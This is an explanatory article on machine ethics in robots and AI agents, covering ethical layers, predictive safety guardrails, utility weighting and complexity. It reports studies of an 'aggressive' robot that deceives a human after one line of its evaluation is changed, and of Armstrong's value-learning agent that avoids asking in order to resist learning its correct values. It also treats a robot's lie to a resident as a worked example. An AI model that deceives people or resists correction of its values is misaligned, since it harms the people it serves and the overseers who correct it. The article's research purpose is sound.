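An agent that ends at the dangerous place gets a safety score of 0.08, one that ends 25 cm away gets 0.5, and one that ends 50 cm away gets 0.92. If the human's predicted safety is above 0.75 (about 36 cm from the danger), the desirability of the action depends on the robot's own safety and on whether it obeys any order. At 0.75 or below, it depends only on the human's safety. The formula follows the three laws in Isaac Asimov's fiction, which require a robot to protect humans first, then obey them, then protect itself. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the laws only to demonstrate the method. The robot's ethics are contained entirely in the formula, and the same simulator could serve a competitive or aggressive robot if the formula were different.

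They ran four experiments with the same code, varying only the goals, the order and the dangerous place.

| Experiment | Danger | The "human" | Order | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, the robot's initial goal | Stands still | None | Went to A instead |
| 2 | B, the robot's initial goal | Stands still | "Go to location B" | Went to B |
| 3 | A | Walks towards A | None | Stopped the human, then went to B |
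| 4 | A | Walks towards A | "Go to location B" | Stopped the human first, then went to B |

In the third experiment, the robot came closer to the danger than the human did, because it could only stop the human by getting in the way. The results match the intended order of priorities in every case, but the conditions were easy for the robot. The human had two possible destinations, stopped whenever something blocked the path, and walked at 0.03 m/s, while the robot moved at 0.08 m/s.

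In an earlier version, described in *An architecture for ethical robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) added a second human, sent the two humans towards A and B, made both places dangerous, and had the robot add up the humans' safety scores. In every run with different walking speeds, the robot went to the slower human, who was further from danger, although one would expect it to save the human closer to danger first and then try for the other. Vanderelst and Winfield had not foreseen this, and traced it to the robot's ethical layer maximising the outcome of a single action.

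Suppose the robot can stop the slow human 1 m from danger or the fast one 0.4 m from danger, and whoever it doesn't stop walks all the way in. Stopping the slow human scores 1.00 + 0.08 = 1.08 and stopping the fast one scores 0.82 + 0.08 = 0.90, so the robot goes to the slow human. If there is time to stop the fast human first and then the slow one, doing both scores 1.82, but a layer that scores one action at a time does not evaluate that plan. The choice can therefore be bad even when the simulation is accurate and the formula is reasonable, because the look-ahead covers only one action.

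To detect such surprises in advance, Vanderelst and Winfield proposed formal verification, in which a program checks mathematically what the robot's decision software can do. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield had already verified the e-puck system. To do so, they replaced its numerical scores with logical comparisons of how severe an outcome is and whether a human or a robot suffers it.

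### Where errors enter

The agent can choose wrongly even when its moral scores are right, because it scores predicted states rather than real ones. Suppose the kitchen robot's model puts the chance of a fall at one in twelve instead of the true one in four. Over three steps, the predicted total is then about +4.1 for mopping now and +2.9 for waiting, so the robot mops, although the true total for mopping is still −7.17. The robot would wait if the model put the chance of a fall above about 10%. A designer who checked only the table of moral utilities would not find the error.

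Errors of this kind can start in the model of the world. Winfield and colleagues programmed the e-puck's simulated world in advance, so the robot could not respond to changes in its environment. Frequent updating corrects a wrong position because the next observation replaces it, but if the model omits a hole in the environment, every new simulation will omit it too.

Predicting what other agents will do is harder. The e-puck's simulator extended H's current heading, and the NAO's assumed that the human would walk straight to whichever known place they were facing. The NAO's simulator would be wrong about a person who glances at one table while walking to another, or who is walking to a third destination. The rescue also depends on the prediction that a human will stop when a robot is in the way. H was programmed to stop, but a person might step around the robot. Vanderelst and Winfield call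 the model of the human potentially the most challenging part of the layer. They think it only has to cover the robot's limited range of uses, as with a nursing robot that estimates a patient's comfort while lifting her.

These errors compound if the agent uses each predicted state to predict the next one. If each step independently has a 95% chance of being right, a ten-step prediction has only about a 60% chance of being right at every step.

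The agent can also fail to consider the best action. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* contrasts the e-puck, which evaluated every destination on its grid, with the NAO, which sampled a few. Both robots considered only places to go, so neither could call out a warning, which would have been the natural thing to do and would have let it help two people at once. Similarly, a home robot that considers only mopping and waiting will not tell the resident that the floor is wet, even if it is able to speak and predicts falls well.

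Vanderelst and Winfield's 2016 design includes a module that generates ethically relevant options in addition to those from the controller. They also proposed feeding the evaluation of simulated outcomes back to that module. If the simulation predicts that opening a door will hit somebody, for example, the module could add the option of warning her first. The NAO robot experiments used fixed kinds of options, so they did not test whether this method finds good actions in a large set of possible actions.

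### Learned predictors

The Bristol simulators used geometry and hand-written assumptions. Recent systems instead use a learned world model, which is trained to predict how an action will change a situation. This extends look-ahead to conversations and office software, which a physics engine can't simulate.

The model in *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these to expected moral utility. For each action an agent might take in a negotiation or mediation, it predicts several possible responses, the probability of each, and the values of outcomes such as goal completion, relationships and privacy costs. The system then compares the actions by their expected values. In the paper's example, a seller can ask for $90, which the buyer accepts with probability 0.6, or $80, which the buyer accepts with probability 0.9.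 Predicting only the most likely response favours $90, since the buyer will probably accept either price. But the expected revenue is $72 at $80 and only $54 at $90, so $80 is the better price.

To train the model, Pham and colleagues saved a conversation at a decision point, ran the same action from there 50 times with other language models playing the other parties, and grouped the responses. In use, the system compares up to four candidate actions. It removes any that it predicts will do clearly worse on the constraints, or that another candidate beats on every criterion, and leaves the final choice to the agent. The model had the best average on 13 of 15 measures across five test environments. In a simulated marketplace, the customer's utility was 273 with the model, against 180 for the same agent without predictions and 256 for a method that averaged 30 simulated continuations per action.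 Predicting several responses with their probabilities, rather than one response, improved outcomes in all five environments.

Customer utility measures one party's gain rather than morality, so the headline figures are better evidence about prediction than about ethics. Language models also judged many of the outcomes. The final values are predicted as if the agent will continue without the world model's guidance, but in use the agent consults the world model again at later turns, so the values describe a policy it isn't following.

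Other systems predict rule violations rather than good and bad outcomes. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) adds a predictive check to agents that operate computers. In one of its examples, an agent gets a project running by changing the computer's main Python installation, but the change later breaks other software that depends on the old version. Before each action, a language model predicts the next state of the screen, describes the likely longer-term effects in words, and lists the safety policies that the action would violate. The program converts the list into a risk score and blocks the action if the score is above a threshold. The agent then gets an explanation and revises its action and its plan.

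On OS-Harm, a test set for such agents, compliance with the policies rose from 87% to 99% and task success from 22% to 35%. On WASP, which tests resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages, compliance rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. The evidence on long-term harm is weaker, because the unprotected agent already complied in 93.2% of the OS-Harm tasks that Chen and colleagues classed as long-term risks, which left little room for improvement. Without the long-term prediction, the system complied in 93.1% of these tasks and completed 22.7%, practically the same as with no protection, so the prediction does seem to matter for them. Chen and colleagues deliberately avoid step-by-step simulation because they consider it unreliable in changing or hostile environments. To look far ahead, their system only has a language model write a sentence about the future.

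Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested whether such predictions themselves make agents safer. They compared an agent without predictions, an agent that could ask for them as advice, and an agent whose actions a predictor could veto. In digital office tasks, they scored how well each agent stayed within its permissions, from 0 to 100. In simulated household tasks, they measured the percentage of runs confirmed as both successful and safe.

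| Model | Office: none | Office: advice | Office: veto | Household: none | Household: advice | Household: veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

The veto improved the office score for all four models, but it helped only one in the household tasks, which are closer to a care robot's work. It also made the models process about six times as much text in the office tasks and three times as much in the household tasks.

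Zhao and colleagues then checked the predictions against recorded runs, up to six actions ahead in the office tasks and three in the household tasks. Beyond the first action, several models missed many more of the risky steps. Their overall accuracy hardly reflected this, because most steps are harmless and a model that predicts "no risk" is usually right. If an agent adds up moral utility over H steps, each missed harm counts as zero, so the later steps contribute little to the sum and the effective horizon is shorter than H.

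A higher safety score doesn't by itself show that foresight made an agent safer, because an agent that gets little done has few chances to overstep its permissions. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the predictor's feedback to Qwen3.5-27B with irrelevant text, the office safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while task completion fell by 10.5. When they inverted the predictions, safety reached 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. They also ran each candidate action in a separate copy of the environment, so that the feedback came from its actual immediate result. The safety score was 84.7, no better than the 85.1 with ordinary predictions, and violations still occurred later in the runs.

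## What the agent's own moral utility measures

An agent that predicted every outcome correctly would still have to score the outcomes. This score, the agent's "own" moral utility, might be how well things go for the agent itself, or the agent's assessment of how well things go for everyone. It might also be a score for the agent's conduct, which rises when the agent does something good and falls when it does something bad.

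### Own welfare, everyone's welfare and own conduct

Suppose the resident is sitting in the garden when it starts to rain, and she doesn't want to go in. The cold is bad for her and the rain damages the robot. The robot can go in without her, hold an umbrella over her, or tell her that her daughter is on the phone, which is false but would bring her in quickly. (The numbers are illustrations, and the robot's "welfare" is only its state of repair.)

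| Action | Robot's welfare | Resident's welfare | Everyone's welfare | Robot's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go in alone | 0 | −10 | −10 | −2 (leaves her in the rain) |
| Hold the umbrella | −5 | −2 | −7 | +2 (shelters her) |
| Lie about the phone | −1 | 0 | −1 | −3 (deceives her) |

The three robots predict the same outcomes and use the same decision rule, but they act differently because they maximise different things. The robot that maximises its own welfare goes in alone, while the one that maximises its conduct score holds the umbrella. The robot that maximises everyone's welfare lies, and it would still lie if its own state of repair were left out of the calculation.

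In act utilitarianism, utility measures everyone's welfare. Scoring the agent's own conduct is one way of rewriting duties as utilities. If each lie scores −3 and the robot adds up its scores over a horizon, it will lie now to avoid having to tell two lies later, because its total is then −3 instead of −6. Someone who thinks lying is wrong wouldn't normally lie just to tell fewer lies overall.

Reducing Suffering's guest essay *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism* argues that conduct is the wrong thing to build into a machine, because the people it affects care about what happens to them, and the agent's good will doesn't help them if they suffer anyway. But the resident may also care about not being deceived. The essay can accommodate this, because it measures welfare by how far people get what they want and accepts that they might want a machine that doesn't behave like a consequentialist.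 If being deceived lowers the resident's welfare by more than 6, the lie totals less than −7, and the robot that maximises everyone's welfare holds the umbrella too.

### Weights over persons

"Everyone's welfare" still leaves open how much each person counts. Gips expressed the options as one weighted sum:

$$\sum_i w_i\, p_i$$

Here pᵢ is the pleasure, happiness or other good that person i would have in the predicted situation, and wᵢ is that person's weight. An ethical egoist gives itself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0. An altruist gives itself 0 and everyone else a positive weight. A utilitarian ideally gives everyone, including itself, the same weight.

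Suppose a robot can choose between two options that affect itself, Ann and Ben. Option X gives them (3, −1, 0) and option Y gives them (−1, 2, 2).

| Weighting | Weights (robot, Ann, Ben) | X | Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 1, 0, 0 | 3 | −1 | X |
| Altruist | 0, 1, 1 | −1 | 4 | Y |
| Equal | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 3 | Y |

The robot doesn't have to be a complete egoist to choose X. If Ann and Ben each have a weight of 1, it chooses X whenever its own weight is above 1.25.

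The result also depends on who counts as a person. Gips asked whether strangers, people in terminal comas, whales and robots count, among others. If the robot doesn't count, its weight is 0 and equal weighting is the same as altruism. If the robot counts but Ben doesn't, X scores 2 and Y scores 1, so a robot that weights everyone it recognises equally picks X, which is worse for both humans.

Gips mentioned two other weightings. One gives more weight to people who are worse off, to address the complaint that utilitarianism may raise total utility at the expense of a few. The other gives more weight to people the agent knows better, which he thought might be how most people judge. A home robot that puts its resident ahead of the neighbours weights people in this second way.

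Giving extra weight to the worse off is more complicated when the agent plans over several steps. Suppose Ann is much worse off than Ben, and a visit from the robot gives Ann +2 or Ben +3. With equal weights, the robot visits Ben. If it counts Ann's gains double, it visits Ann, because 4 is more than 3. But after a few visits, Ann may no longer be worse off. If the weights stay fixed over the horizon, the robot keeps favouring her. If they change with her situation, the state has to record how well off each person is, and the planner has to update the weights in every simulated future.

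### One line of code

*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) shows how changing the weights affects a real robot. In the experiment, two humanoid NAO robots played a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two marked places on the floor served as response buttons, one correct and one incorrect. One robot played the human, who didn't know which was which. The other knew the correct button and had an Ethical Layer like the one in the earlier NAO experiments.

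The assistant had five options: do nothing, go to the left or right button, or point to the left or right button. For each option, it predicted where it and the human would end up, then scored both positions on the same safety curve as before, with the incorrect button as the dangerous place.

They then ran the same program with three versions of the line that turns the two scores into one.

| Robot | Value it maximises | Human heads for the correct button | Human heads for the incorrect button |
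|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Human's score | Does nothing | Points out the correct button, and she switches |
| Competitive | Its own score | Goes to the correct button and blocks her | Goes to the correct button and lets her lose |
| Aggressive | Minus the human's score | Points out the incorrect button, and she switches | Does nothing |

In Gips's terms, the ethical robot has the altruist's weights and the competitive robot has the egoist's. The aggressive robot gives the human a weight of −1, which isn't on Gips's list. The robot gains nothing from her loss and never goes to the correct button itself. It misleads her by predicting that she will follow its advice, so better predictions would make it more harmful.

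The experiment was a very small demonstration, with three repetitions of each condition in the published traces. The "human" was programmed to trust the robot's pointing, and a real person might stop trusting it after losing once. But the main point, that the robot's ethics lie entirely in the evaluation, doesn't depend on how people respond.

Vanderelst and Winfield call the result hardly surprising in the conference version, *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), and draw a stronger conclusion there. They argue that the risk of someone changing the evaluation casts serious doubt on putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all. A manufacturer could add subtler behaviour that exploits vulnerable customers, a user or support engineer could choose bad settings, or an attacker could alter a whole fleet of driverless cars. Fixed settings would prevent users' mistakes,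 and encryption would make an attack harder, but Vanderelst and Winfield don't expect either to stop a determined attacker.

An attacker can also misuse a robot that has no explicit ethics. Vanderelst and Winfield reply that turning such a robot into a weapon takes much more work, whereas an explicitly ethical robot concentrates its behaviour in a few rules. The experiment supports the point about concentration, since one line was enough, but it doesn't measure how hard either kind of robot is to break into. Having the ethics in one place also makes them easier to inspect, which matters more when the likely problem is a designer's mistake rather than an attack.

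### When every agent maximises its own utility

A self-interested robot can also do badly by its own standard when it deals with others like it. *Human-like Morality and Ethics for Robots* (Kuipers, 2016) starts from the textbook definition of a rational agent as one that maximises its expected utility. In practice, Kuipers writes, this usually means the agent's own expected discounted reward. He accepts that utility could in principle cover the welfare of everyone in society, but says that this is much harder and that AI researchers seldom seriously propose it.

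His objection rests on games such as the Prisoners' Dilemma. Suppose two robots in neighbouring flats use the same charger, and each can share it or try to take it all. Each cell lists the first robot's benefit, then the second's.

| | Second robot shares | Second robot grabs |
|---|---|---|
| First robot shares | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First robot grabs | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first robot gets more by grabbing whether the second shares (5 rather than 3) or grabs (1 rather than 0). Both therefore grab and get 1 each, although sharing would have given them 3 each. Repeating the game a fixed number of times doesn't help if both robots plan by backward induction. They grab in the last round, so sharing in the round before earns nothing in return, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round.

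Robots that maximise the sum of both benefits don't have this problem. Sharing gives a total of 6 rather than 5 if the other robot shares, and 5 rather than 2 if it grabs. Kuipers's objection therefore applies to maximising the agent's own welfare, not to maximising expected utility in general. However, unselfish robots can have the same problem. If the numbers are benefits to the residents, and each robot counts only its own resident's benefit, both robots grab again because they weight the same people differently.

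Kuipers proposes shared norms as a remedy, such as driving on one side of the road or limiting how many animals each farmer grazes on common land. Norms depend on trust, so agents must also signal that they will follow them. For example, a self-driving car in a narrow street should slow down visibly, partly to show other people that it is responding to the risk. Kuipers bases his argument on the games and on research on human morality, and reports no trial with robots.

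### Measuring well-being and pricing harm

The weighted sum also needs numbers for pᵢ that mean the same thing for different people, which is the measurement problem that troubled Gips. The difference between 1 and 2 has to be as large as the difference between 5 and 6, and one unit has to be worth as much for Ann as for Ben, so ranking each person's outcomes isn't enough. A person's choices between gambles can fix the relative sizes of the differences in her own well-being, but not the unit, so we can't use them to compare Ann's unit with Ben's. In the example with X and Y, halving the units for Ann and Ben makes X worth 2.5 and Y worth 1, and the robot switches from Y to X. Choosing a unit has the same effect as choosing a weight, so giving everyone a weight of 1 doesn't establish that the robot treats them equally.

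*Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism* answers part of the objection by replacing pleasure with preferences. It argues that nobody can define pleasure or pain for every kind of agent without relying on what the agent prefers. The robot can infer preferences from behaviour, but it still has to compare how strong different people's preferences are. The essay places humans above mice and mice above bacteria on a scale of preference strength, but it is much harder to rank the preferences of two people who disagree about lunch.

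A more modest reply is that the robot often doesn't need an exact unit. With equal weights, Y beats X whenever a unit for Ann and Ben is worth more than 0.8 of the robot's. A designer who is confident of this can ignore the exact figure. The robot could run the same check in other cases and ask a person when the answer changes within the plausible range. This works less well for close decisions, where the exact unit matters.

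Even with an agreed unit, adding up scores means that enough smaller harms or benefits can outweigh any harm. If an injury scores −10 and a death −100, ten injuries are as bad as one death. A robot that could prevent either eleven injuries or one death would prevent the injuries. In the kitchen example, ten steps with a clean floor make up for one step with an injured resident. If a robot added up Cloos's suggested scores across people, two high fevers (−800 each) would be worse than one death (−1000).

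*Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) states such rates openly. Its robot has to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. Losing the object scores −10. Losing the robot scores −5 if its owner values the object more and −20 if the owner values the robot more. Asking the owner which they value more scores −0.5, so asking twenty times scores the same as losing the object.

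Someone who thinks a death is worse than any number of injuries will reject every rate of this kind. Making the penalty for death larger only raises the number of injuries needed to match it. There are two ways to change the structure instead:

- **A ceiling on injuries.** Suppose n injuries together score −100 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ). The first injury counts −10, as before, but the total never reaches −100. The cost is that the tenth person's injury counts only −3.9, although it hurts as much as the first person's.
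- **A strict ranking.** The robot compares deaths first and looks at injuries only if the options tie. This works when outcomes are certain. When they are uncertain, a difference of one in a billion in the risk of death outweighs any number of injuries, and exact ties are so rare that injuries hardly ever matter.

A defender of exchange rates can also reply that everybody uses them. A robot that drives the resident to a doctor for a sprained wrist accepts a tiny risk of a fatal crash to treat a minor injury. Any robot that makes such trips acts on some rate, and people can criticise a written rate more easily than a hidden one. This is a good argument against refusing all trade-offs, but it doesn't show that a single rate is right in every case, and the plain sum requires one.

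### What consequentialism leaves open

Weights, units and rates are only some of the choices. In *Which consequentialism?*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) call such choices "free variables" of consequentialism, parts of the theory that must take some value even though people's intuitions about the best value conflict. *Moral divergence*, LessWrong's summary of their argument, gives examples. Utilitarians who care about pleasure and pain disagree about how much each experience is worth. Those who care about preferences disagree about what a preference is, and about whether it has to come true or the person only has to feel that it has.

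In the earlier example, the robot's lie that the resident's daughter was coming scored 5 at the first step because the resident was delighted. If utility counts her preference only when it is fulfilled, the lie scores 0 at that step, since her daughter isn't coming. Telling the truth scores 1, so the robot tells the truth even with a horizon of one step.

Another open choice is whether to add or average people's utilities. Both methods rank actions the same way for a fixed group, but their rankings can differ when the robot's actions change who is in the group. Suppose the robot counts the utility of the people in the house and can invite Ben to lunch. Without him, Ann has a utility of 4. With him, Ann and Ben have 3 each. Inviting Ben raises the total from 4 to 6 but lowers the average from 4 to 3, so the robot invites him if it adds utilities but not if it averages them.

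According to the LessWrong summary, Shulman and colleagues argue that these disputes could matter in practice for machines, even though human consequentialists with different theories behave in roughly similar ways. Research in moral psychology suggests that people's moral decisions come mostly from unconscious intuitions, and that the theories they cite are largely justifications after the fact. People with different theories may therefore act alike because they have similar intuitions. A machine with only the explicit theory would lack those intuitions and act on whatever the theory implied.

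They don't recommend simply learning the values from examples either, because a machine may generalise wrongly. They want designers to draw on moral psychology when formulating the theory. In a companion paper, *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* (2009), they still favour agents with explicit utilities over outcomes, on the grounds that rules tied to particular situations fail in new ones. But they note that people can't discover the causes of their own moral intuitions by introspection, which makes the right utility hard to write down.

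### Learning the utility

A designer who can't write the utility down might have the agent learn it from people. The agent then has some values while it is still acquiring others. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, showed that its existing values can give it a reason to influence what it learns. It could question people who are tired, ask leading questions, or not ask at all.

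Armstrong's example, "Cake or Death", has an agent that can bake one cake or kill three people. It thinks it equally likely that baking cakes or killing people is the right thing to do, and it can ask which. Each cake is worth 1 if cakes are right, and each death is worth 1 if deaths are right. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

$$\sum_{w} P(w \mid e,a) \sum_{u} u(w)\, P(C(u) \mid w)$$

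Here w is a possible world, e is the evidence so far, u is a candidate utility function, and C(u) means that u is the correct one. The agent scores each world by all the candidate utilities, weighted by how likely each is to be correct *in that world*.

The result changes if the agent mistakenly uses its present 50–50 belief in every world when it calculates the last term. If it asks and hears "cake", it will bake one cake, which is worth 0.5 under its present belief. If it hears "death", it will kill three people, which is worth 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average, while killing three people without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. It judges its later choices by its present values, which gives it a reason to resist learning.

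With the formula as written, asking is worth 2, because each answer makes the agent's later action fully right. But the agent still prefers not to ask if it has worked out that the answer would be "cake" and its belief about what is right stays at 50–50 until it hears the answer. In that case, asking leads to one cake, worth 1, and not asking leads to three deaths, worth 1.5.

Armstrong's remedy is a condition he calls "conservation of expected ethics". Whatever the agent does, its expected future belief about which utility is correct must equal its present belief. An agent that is sure it will hear "cake" must then already believe that cakes are right, so it gains nothing by not asking. The condition must also hold given any particular fact. Otherwise an agent that can make three of one thing and one of the other, and that expects to hear "the right one is whichever is harder", would still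 avoid asking, since the answer would cut its expected score from 1.5 to 1. Armstrong was unsure how to build an agent that meets the full condition, or whether the condition is too strong to be useful.

Armstrong therefore proposed a second design, which compensates the agent for any change in expected utility when its values change. When the agent switches from utility u to utility v, it adds a constant equal to what it expected under u minus what it expects under v. If it expected 10 under u and expects 4 under v, the constant is 6 and its expected total stays at 10. The agent then has no reason to resist the change or bring it about, but it also has no reason to protect anything it will value later. A robot that will soon switch from cleaning to caring would throw out the resident's medicine today if that made the floor slightly cleaner. Armstrong acknowledges this kind of sacrifice and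 says indifference requires it.

Abel and colleagues treat the correct utility as a hidden fact about the world. In their partially observable MDP, the hidden state is "cake" or "death", and the answer to the question is an observation that depends on that state. The agent maximises the same objective throughout, and only its belief about the hidden state changes. An agent that expects to hear "cake" must already believe the state is "cake", so Armstrong's subtler problem doesn't arise.

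| Plan | If cakes are right | If killing is right | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake now | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill now | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then act | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The best plan is to ask, but asking yields no utility until the next step, so the agent's choice depends on the horizon H and the discount factor γ. With H = 1, asking is worth 0 and the agent kills three people. With H = 2, asking is worth 2γ, so the agent asks only if γ is above 0.75. A learning agent with a short horizon or heavy discounting can therefore act on a guess about morality even when it could learn the answer by asking.

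The table also assumes that a cake, if cakes are right, is worth as much as a death, if deaths are right. If a cake were worth 4, baking now would beat killing now by 2 to 1.5. This comparison is between moral theories rather than between people. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* points out that an agent can add up theories' weighted scores only if the theories share a scale, and that it is often unclear how to create one.

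Abel and colleagues see it as an advantage that the agent weighs the harm it would do by finding out what is right. It would not perform horrible medical experiments on people to learn whether such experiments are wrong, provided it already assigns enough probability to their being very bad. The designer also has to specify which utilities are possible and how people's answers relate to the true utility. Abel and colleagues leave open who should teach the agent and what it should do when teachers disagree. If it combines their preferences, it again needs a weight for each person.

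What the agent should learn from people is also unsettled. *New paper* (2016), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents Kaj Sotala's argument that value learning had no satisfactory definition of human values and that preferences were not enough. He proposed treating values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function, its estimate of how good different situations are. Kuipers suggested instead that a robot could recognise patterns such as care or harm in what it sees and use the strength of the match as a reward while it learns how to act. He admitted that this recognition is hard. A picture of a man clubbing a seal is clear, but a picture of an older boy apparently taking a younger boy's lunch money might show something harmless.

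In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein describe a later design in which the system optimises its task while following a separate ethical framework, rather than combining task and ethics in one learned number. The robot's score for a clean floor no longer has to include a value for the resident's safety, but the designer still has to specify what the framework requires.

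## How the length of the look-ahead affects choices and computing cost

The agent has to add up moral utility for every future it compares, and the number of futures grows exponentially with the horizon H. A robot with five possible actions at each step has 5 sequences to compare at H = 1, 25 at H = 2 and 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 at H = 10. Each extra step multiplies the number of sequences by five, so a computer five times as fast can look only one step further ahead in the same time. At a million sequences a second, ten steps take about 10 seconds, fifteen take eight and a half hours, and twenty take three years.

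These figures assume that each action has only one possible outcome. If each action has three possible outcomes, every step multiplies the number of futures by 15 rather than 5, and ten steps give about 577 billion futures.

### What dynamic programming, pruning and sampling save

Dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes backward induction, solves each smaller problem once and reuses the answer. If mopping and then fetching the post may leave the robot in the same state as doing them in the opposite order, it needs to work out what can follow from that state only once. With 1,000 states, five actions, three outcomes per action and ten steps, backward induction needs 1,000 × 5 × 3 × 10 = 150,000 calculations, and doubling the horizon only doubles that number. This efficiency depends on having few states. Twenty yes-or-no facts make about a million states, and forty make about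 a trillion. At that size, a forward search that visits only the states reachable from the current one may need less computation.

Pruning means dropping a plan before evaluating all its steps. Suppose the robot has found a ten-step plan worth 20 and has an upper limit of 4 on the score of any step. If another plan scores −40 over its first two steps, the other eight can raise its total to −8 at most, so the robot can skip all 390,625 ways of continuing it. Pruning never discards the best plan as long as the limit of 4 is correct, but it saves little computation when plans differ only in their last few steps.

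Moral rules can also prune the search. Banning two of the five actions leaves 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, less than 1% of the original number, but may remove the plan with the highest total utility. *Bounded Morality* models deontology this way, as a set of hard limits on the search. The rules have to hold at every step and for everyone the agent represents, so a longer horizon or a larger group leaves fewer permitted plans, and sometimes none.

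To handle chance, the agent simulates a limited number of randomly drawn outcomes for each plan and averages their total utilities. The number of runs it needs depends on how much the totals vary, not on how many outcomes are possible. This sampling can miss rare disasters. If a plan carries a 1-in-1,000 risk of killing someone, there is about a 90% chance that none of 100 simulated runs will include a death, and the plan will then look harmless.

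### What the complexity results measure

Complexity theory studies how fast the computation needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger, regardless of which computer runs it. The results on ethics use five classes of yes-or-no problems.

| Class | What belongs to it |
|---|---|
| P | Problems that a computer can solve in time growing no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. Theorists call these tractable. |
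| NP | Problems where, if the answer is yes, some piece of evidence lets a computer confirm it that quickly, even if finding the evidence is slow |
| co-NP | The same for the answer no |
| PSPACE | Problems that a computer can solve with memory growing no faster than a fixed power of the size, however long it takes |
| EXPTIME | Problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, for example time that doubles with each added fact |

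P lies inside both NP and co-NP, which lie inside PSPACE, which lies inside EXPTIME. A problem is "hard" for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and "complete" if it also belongs to the class. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P, but most theorists believe it is, and the known methods for PSPACE-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case.

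Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, defined a condition for each of hedonism, consequentialism and deontology that an agent must satisfy to evaluate an action, and analysed how long each condition takes to satisfy. Hedonism was the least complex, while consequentialism and deontology were in equivalent complexity classes. Stenseke and Balkenius (2022), in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, report that Reynolds found both to take exponential time in the worst case.

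Lindner and colleagues studied how hard it is to check whether a finished plan is permissible, and found a large difference between the two theories.

| Principle | What the check has to cover | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | The moral label of each action in the plan | Time proportional to the plan's length |
| Do no harm | Every way of leaving out some of the plan's actions | co-NP-complete |
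| Asimov's first law | Every plan that might have prevented the harm | PSPACE-complete |
| Utilitarianism | Every state that any plan could reach | PSPACE-complete |

The do-no-harm check determines whether a harm would have happened anyway if the agent had skipped part of the plan. A plan of ten actions has 1,024 subsets to consider, and a plan of thirty has over a billion.

The proof for utilitarianism turns any planning puzzle into a moral question by adding two buttons, each worth 1. The first always works, and the second works only in a state where the puzzle's goal holds. The agent's plan is to press the first button and stop. A utilitarian can permit this plan only if no reachable state is worth 2, meaning the puzzle has no solution. Judging a one-action plan is therefore as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary puzzle is solvable, which is PSPACE-complete.

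Lindner and colleagues set no limit on the length of the alternative plans. Limiting them to H steps makes the utilitarian check easier. If H is no larger than the description of the problem, the check belongs to co-NP, because one better plan within the limit proves the original plan impermissible and is quick to verify. No fast general method is known for co-NP problems, however. If H is fixed at ten, trying every sequence counts as tractable, because the number of sequences is the tenth power of the number of actions. But with 100 actions there are 10²⁰ sequences, too many to try in practice.

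The findings of Reynolds and of Lindner and colleagues are compatible for consequentialism, since everything in PSPACE is also in EXPTIME, although Stenseke and Balkenius call them conflicting. The findings do differ on deontology, but the linear result there assumes that a modeller has already labelled every action as good, neutral or bad. A robot has a much harder task if it must work out whether a vague answer about the resident's daughter amounts to deceiving her.

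Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, states that such rule-following assumes that the agent recognises the situation correctly and that the prescribed action is right in every instance of it. If both hold, the agent can look up its action in constant time, but it needs enough memory to store a rule for every possible input. Stenseke finds that applying general rules, reasoning with moral logic and learning morality from examples also have intractable versions.

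The consequentialist analysis starts with an agent that has perfect foresight: it can query an oracle that instantly gives the value of any plan. The agent may use each available action no more than once. If order matters, finding the best plan of up to two actions from n available actions takes n² queries. With no limit on plan length, four available actions require 64 queries and ten require 9,864,100. The number of queries would grow this way even if the predictions required no computation and were never wrong.

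Without an oracle, prediction also requires computation. Cloos wanted his Utilibot to predict harm with Bayesian networks, but Stenseke cites proofs that computing probabilities in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, even approximately. The computation is easy in networks with a simple structure, such as a single chain of causes. A designer can use only simple networks, but they may leave out a cause that matters.

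A bounded horizon helps most when the agent sees only part of the state, as in the "Cake or Death" model of Abel and colleagues. No program can find the best policy for every such problem when the horizon is unlimited (the task is undecidable). A finite horizon makes the task PSPACE-complete, so a program can solve it, although it may be very slow.

Some decision problems are hard even to approximate. Stenseke's example is a kindergarten with more children than babysitters. A babysitter who attends to a child learns what that child is doing, while the unattended children move about and may get into mischief. Deciding whom to watch at each moment is a version of the "restless bandit" problem, which is in general PSPACE-hard even to approximate. A robot that has to check on several residents faces a similar problem.

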